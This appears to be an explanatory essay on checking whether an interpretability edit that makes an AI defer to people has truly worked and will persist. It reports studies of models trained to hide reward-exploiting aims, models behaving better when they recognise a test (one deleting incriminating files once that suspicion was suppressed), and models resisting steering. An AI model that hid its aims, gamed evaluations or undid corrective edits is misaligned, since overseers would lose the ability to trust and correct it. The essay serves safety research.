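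## How would anyone know that the edit had worked and would last?

Suppose researchers edit the hospital AI, and it now asks the staff before cutting power to any ward. The edit may have worked as intended, but it may also have produced this behaviour through a mechanism the researchers don't know about, changed something they didn't test, or created a habit that will fade with further training. Researchers need different evidence to rule out each of these problems.

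### When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a feature can pass the causal test even if the network never uses it.

The problem arises when researchers copy only part of an activation from one prompt to another. Suppose a layer's activation is two numbers, (x, y), where x is 1 when the model has grounds for doubt and −1 when it doesn't. Later layers don't use x. They do use y, and a higher y makes the model ask for help, but y is 0 on every prompt.

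Now we copy only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from a doubtful prompt, (1, 0), into a safe one, (−1, 0). The two activations differ by √2 along that direction, so the patch adds (1, 1) and the result is (0, 1). Since y has risen to 1, the model asks for help. Doubt never raises y when the model runs normally, even though this result makes the diagonal look like a "doubt" direction. The table compares this patch with two others.

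| Copied from the doubtful prompt | Resulting activations | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| The part along (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a real feed-forward layer. It seemed to encode the positions of names in a sentence, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in feed-forward layers, because many patterns of neuron activity don't change the output of the layer's second matrix. They think patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

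"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" showed that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, the kind that ROME makes. This could explain why ROME can insert a fact into a layer that never stored it. An edit for self-doubt could likewise open a pathway that the model's own grounds for doubt don't activate.

Other researchers dispute this interpretation, but the table suggests a check that doesn't depend on it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when researchers split an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. In the table, +1 and −1 add up to 0. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

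Tanyel and Ayvaz applied this to distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction to copy. Its usual training objective rewards a larger effect on the output. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, copying the learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole review. An unusually strong effect may therefore come from the search method. Anyone who thinks they have found a direction for doubt should also copy the whole activation from a doubtful prompt and compare the effects.

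### Several explanations that fit one network

The results of even a sound experiment may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every candidate explanation.

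Many parts of the network could each do the whole task alone, and the same part had several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms both matched the network perfectly in tests that intervened on its neurons, and each algorithm fitted in several places in the network.

This matters for editing because the choice of edit depends on which explanation one accepts. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". To make the network answer "true" when both inputs are true, somebody who accepted the first explanation would disable the step that detects "both", but the second explanation has no such step.

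Nobody can list all the possible explanations for a language model, so nobody knows how many alternatives there are to a proposed "doubt mechanism". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this ambiguity lies behind many failures in the field, because explanations that fit the same data equally well can lead to completely different predictions about new cases. Two such explanations of an edited AI could therefore lead to different predictions about how it would respond to an unfamiliar plan.

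### Searching for changes nobody expected

An edit can also have side effects. Standard tests would probably show if the hospital AI had become worse at arithmetic, but they only detect problems that somebody thought to test for. To practise finding problems nobody anticipated, researchers run blind audits, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the first group taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the AIs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. The group trained Claude to exploit 47 of these flaws, and it then exploited others it hadn't practised, which suggests that it had a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The group also trained it to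 hide this aim.

Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim. On the most successful team, one researcher found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes by using a sparse autoencoder to look for features connected with AI misbehaviour. Finding those documents was the breakthrough for all three teams. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, did not discover the aim.

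A direct weight edit leaves no training documents to find, so auditors of an edited AI would be in a position more like the fourth team's. But one team's failure is weak evidence, and the exercise gave some support to tools that look inside the model. An ordinary text search found the documents as easily as the autoencoder did, but only when the auditors searched for AI misbehaviour. When they started from a recipe for a chocolate omelette, the text search found more recipes, while the autoencoder showed features about flawed reward models. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

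In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran audits on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated them and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0 per cent by having another AI write many passages of text for the model to continue. Tools that read or alter activations helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on example conversations, they barely changed it. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall rate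 to 22.3 per cent.

One of the 14 behaviours was excessive deference to users, which is an obvious risk of a corrigibility edit. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs by chatting, and in 41 of 64 when it could read transcripts from a separate automated tester.

A more capable investigator might do better, but real side effects could also be harder to find than planted ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that showed a planted behaviour about equally often, and found that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools detect it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers usually train such models only to show the target behaviour, and that they should also check that the models' abilities and activations stay natural. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether tools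 that help with planted behaviours also help with unplanted ones.

People checking an edit can at least compare the edited model with the original. The comparison would show that something had changed, but they would still have to work out what the change would do in situations they hadn't tried.

### When the AI recognises the test

Behavioural tests are informative only if the AI behaves in them as it would in real use. Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested can make it behave worse, as it did in the blackmail tests on Claude. Anthropic had already tried suppressing this suspicion in several sets of tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

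Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave. The model said that it might be in a test in over 80 per cent of them, and it misbehaved in none. Anthropic then steered against directions related to this suspicion. Some were sparse-autoencoder features, and others came from pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

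Suppressing the suspicion made the model misbehave in up to 8 or 9 per cent of the scenarios, though suppressing most directions had a smaller effect or none. Steering against ten random features of the same size produced no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the scenarios without any steering.

In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance period when nobody would log the deletion. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers used steering to suppress its suspicion of being tested, it deleted the files. This suggests that unstated suspicion can affect a model's behaviour. But the steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning, or the direction used for steering may have included some of its ethical concerns as well as its suspicion.

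The effect also varied between tests. Suppressing suspicion led to only one or a few cases of misbehaviour in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in scenarios about financial crime. Suspicion therefore seems to explain part of the model's good behaviour but not all of it. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, couldn't rule out that suspicion was partly responsible for its low rate of deception.

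Training can improve a model's test results by making it more suspicious of the tests. During Sonnet 4.5's training, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" became more active in the 100 scenarios, and suppressing it increased misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that the feature was probably responsible for part of the model's improvement on such tests. A corrigibility edit might appear to succeed for the same reason. If editing the hospital AI's self-doubt also made it doubt that its situation was real, it might ask permission in every test but not in the hospital.

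Later models have the same problem. Simon Willison quotes a passage from Claude Haiku 4.5's system card saying that Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model had so often recognised them as tests. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's suspicion of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with harmful requests. This could mean that the model is less safe in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking for a test may be one of the ways it recognises misuse, and it may do this with real users too. Zvi thinks it shouldn't be difficult to find out which.

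The results for Mythos Preview are more reassuring about corrigibility. According to an unofficial summary, hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing the model's suspicion that it was being tested had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 doesn't always say when it suspects a test.

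Asking a model afterwards whether it was in a test won't show whether it recognised the test at the time, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* points out. The model in that paper learned to add a marker to answers in which it recognised a test. Researchers can use the marked answers to check their detectors of test recognition before using them on other models. People testing an edited AI would need such a detector, and would also have to check that the edit hadn't made the AI more suspicious.

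### Resistance from inside the network

Even a real change may not last. In 2023, McGrath and others, whom Makelov and colleagues cite, found backup components in language models. These are normally inactive but take over when researchers remove another component. If an edit removed the main source of an AI's confidence in its plans, a backup might restore some of that confidence.

Some models can also recover while an intervention is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability.

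Llama restarted 7.4 per cent of its answers in this way, and 3.8 per cent were restarts that improved the answer. Four smaller models recovered in under 1 per cent of cases. Without steering, none of the models restarted any of 7,892 answers.

Most of this ability seems to come from the model reading what it has just written. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself at least as often as the steered model did, and far more successfully, but this doesn't fully explain how the steered model stayed on topic afterwards. The researchers also found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that contribute to the restarts. Setting them to zero reduced the share of restarted answers from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent.

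The rates are low, and the study tested steering towards irrelevant subjects, which produces obvious mistakes in the text. Steering an AI towards doubt might not produce anything that looks like a mistake. The study also didn't test weight edits.

But one of its results is awkward for Ruthenis, who wants an AI that monitors its own reasoning. When the prompt told Llama to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted 31.7 per cent of its answers and recovered in 14.8 per cent. Better self-monitoring could also help an AI correct the effects of an edit. McKenzie and colleagues note that a model has no way to distinguish harmful steering from steering meant to make it safer.

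### What further training does to an edit

Experiments on edited facts support Ruthenis's concern that further training could break the edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into several models, trained the models on unrelated tasks, and checked which edits survived. The table shows the percentage of edits that worked in the tests with 1,000 edits at a time and further training on common-sense questions. The middle column is for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

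| Model and editing method | Before further training | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

In most cases, further training unrelated to the edited facts removed many of the edits. How many will be lost is hard to predict. Training all the weights removed most of the MEMIT edits in Llama 2, but in GPT-2 XL slightly more MEMIT edits worked after the training than before.

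AlphaEdit's weakness may come from how it protects older knowledge, which is by writing new facts in unused directions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that further training can freely overwrite those directions because doing so doesn't make the model worse at its training task. The same could happen to a doubt that the AI rarely needs during training.

Freezing the edited layers wouldn't necessarily protect the edit either. When the researchers trained only the other layers, the edits decayed more than when they trained every layer. An edit depends on the rest of the network, so changes elsewhere can disable it.

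*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that models lose edited facts more easily than facts from their original training. About 80 per cent of the original knowledge it tested survived every kind of further training. A model can therefore answer a test question about an edited fact correctly and still be more likely to lose that fact in later training than one it learned originally.

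These studies tested direct edits to facts, and beliefs implanted by training on documents may last longer. *AuditBench* provides weak evidence for this. Its document-trained models kept their hidden behaviours through a second round of training, but that round included new examples of the behaviours, so it wasn't a fair test of whether they would fade.

### A more capable AI may represent things differently

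The edit must also keep working as the AI becomes more capable. The AI's representation of "my reasoning may be unsound" could move, split into several features or become less important to its decisions. An edit that relied on the old representation might then have little effect or a different effect.

The closest evidence comes from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), which followed Olmo, a model family whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. Probes could already detect evaluation awareness in the base models. It became stronger during fine-tuning on example answers and then stayed stable, but steering had a larger effect at every successive stage. The same kind of intervention can therefore have a different effect later in training, even when the representation is stable.

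The effect of steering can also shrink. In Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5, suppressing suspicion caused more misbehaviour in an earlier version of the model than in the final one. The experiments measured different things, but together they suggest that researchers would have to recheck an edit's strength after each round of training. Neither experiment followed a model from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and Ruthenis's edit would have to survive that change.

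### How much understanding should researchers aim for?

Researchers disagree about whether to try to understand networks well enough to answer these questions in advance. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study on misleading patches, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the team stopped aiming for a near-complete understanding of networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety, finds tasks it can measure on today's models, and judges its methods by whether they help with those tasks.

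One of his reasons is the work on Sonnet 4.5. He credits its success to a very simple method, subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, and says years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing useful to it. The evidence in the system card is more mixed. In longer automated audits, one of the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour was a sparse-autoencoder feature, and the other came from a pair of prompts.

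He also draws on his team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team at first judged the autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations, and he thinks it learned little that way. When the team tried them on practical tasks, it found that they were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simpler probes and steering vectors were better at detecting or changing a concept researchers had already chosen.

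Critics reply that this approach counts only measurable improvement as progress. A method can improve a score without teaching anybody how the model works, and a real discovery about the model may not improve any score yet. If interpretability always has to compete with simpler methods on today's tasks, researchers may abandon work that would have proved useful later. In *AuditBench*, for example, better prompts beat looking inside the models, but a prompt that reveals excessive deference doesn't show which weights to change.

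Some of the Sokoban research supports the ambitious side. Taufeeque and colleagues could improve their agent by editing its weights because they knew what those weights did. A more complete understanding could also help people predict how an edited AI would behave in untested situations, which is what they would most need to know about its deference.

But an ambitious programme might not provide that assurance either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that explanations often miss other mechanisms behind the same behaviour, that behaviour spread over many tokens is hard to explain, and that confirming a mechanism doesn't guarantee control of the behaviour. Researchers may also never find a single correct explanation for a language model, since even a network with six hidden neurons has several perfect ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers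 could instead accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, which is close to Nanda's view.

For Ruthenis's edit, the disagreement depends partly on whether researchers get a second attempt. Nanda's approach relies on trying something, measuring the result and trying again, which works well with models that people can safely restart. If an edit to a newly general AI failed and the AI could hide the failure, researchers might have no useful measurement to learn from. They would have to practise on weaker models first, but the survey warns that an intervention that works on one model may not work on another.
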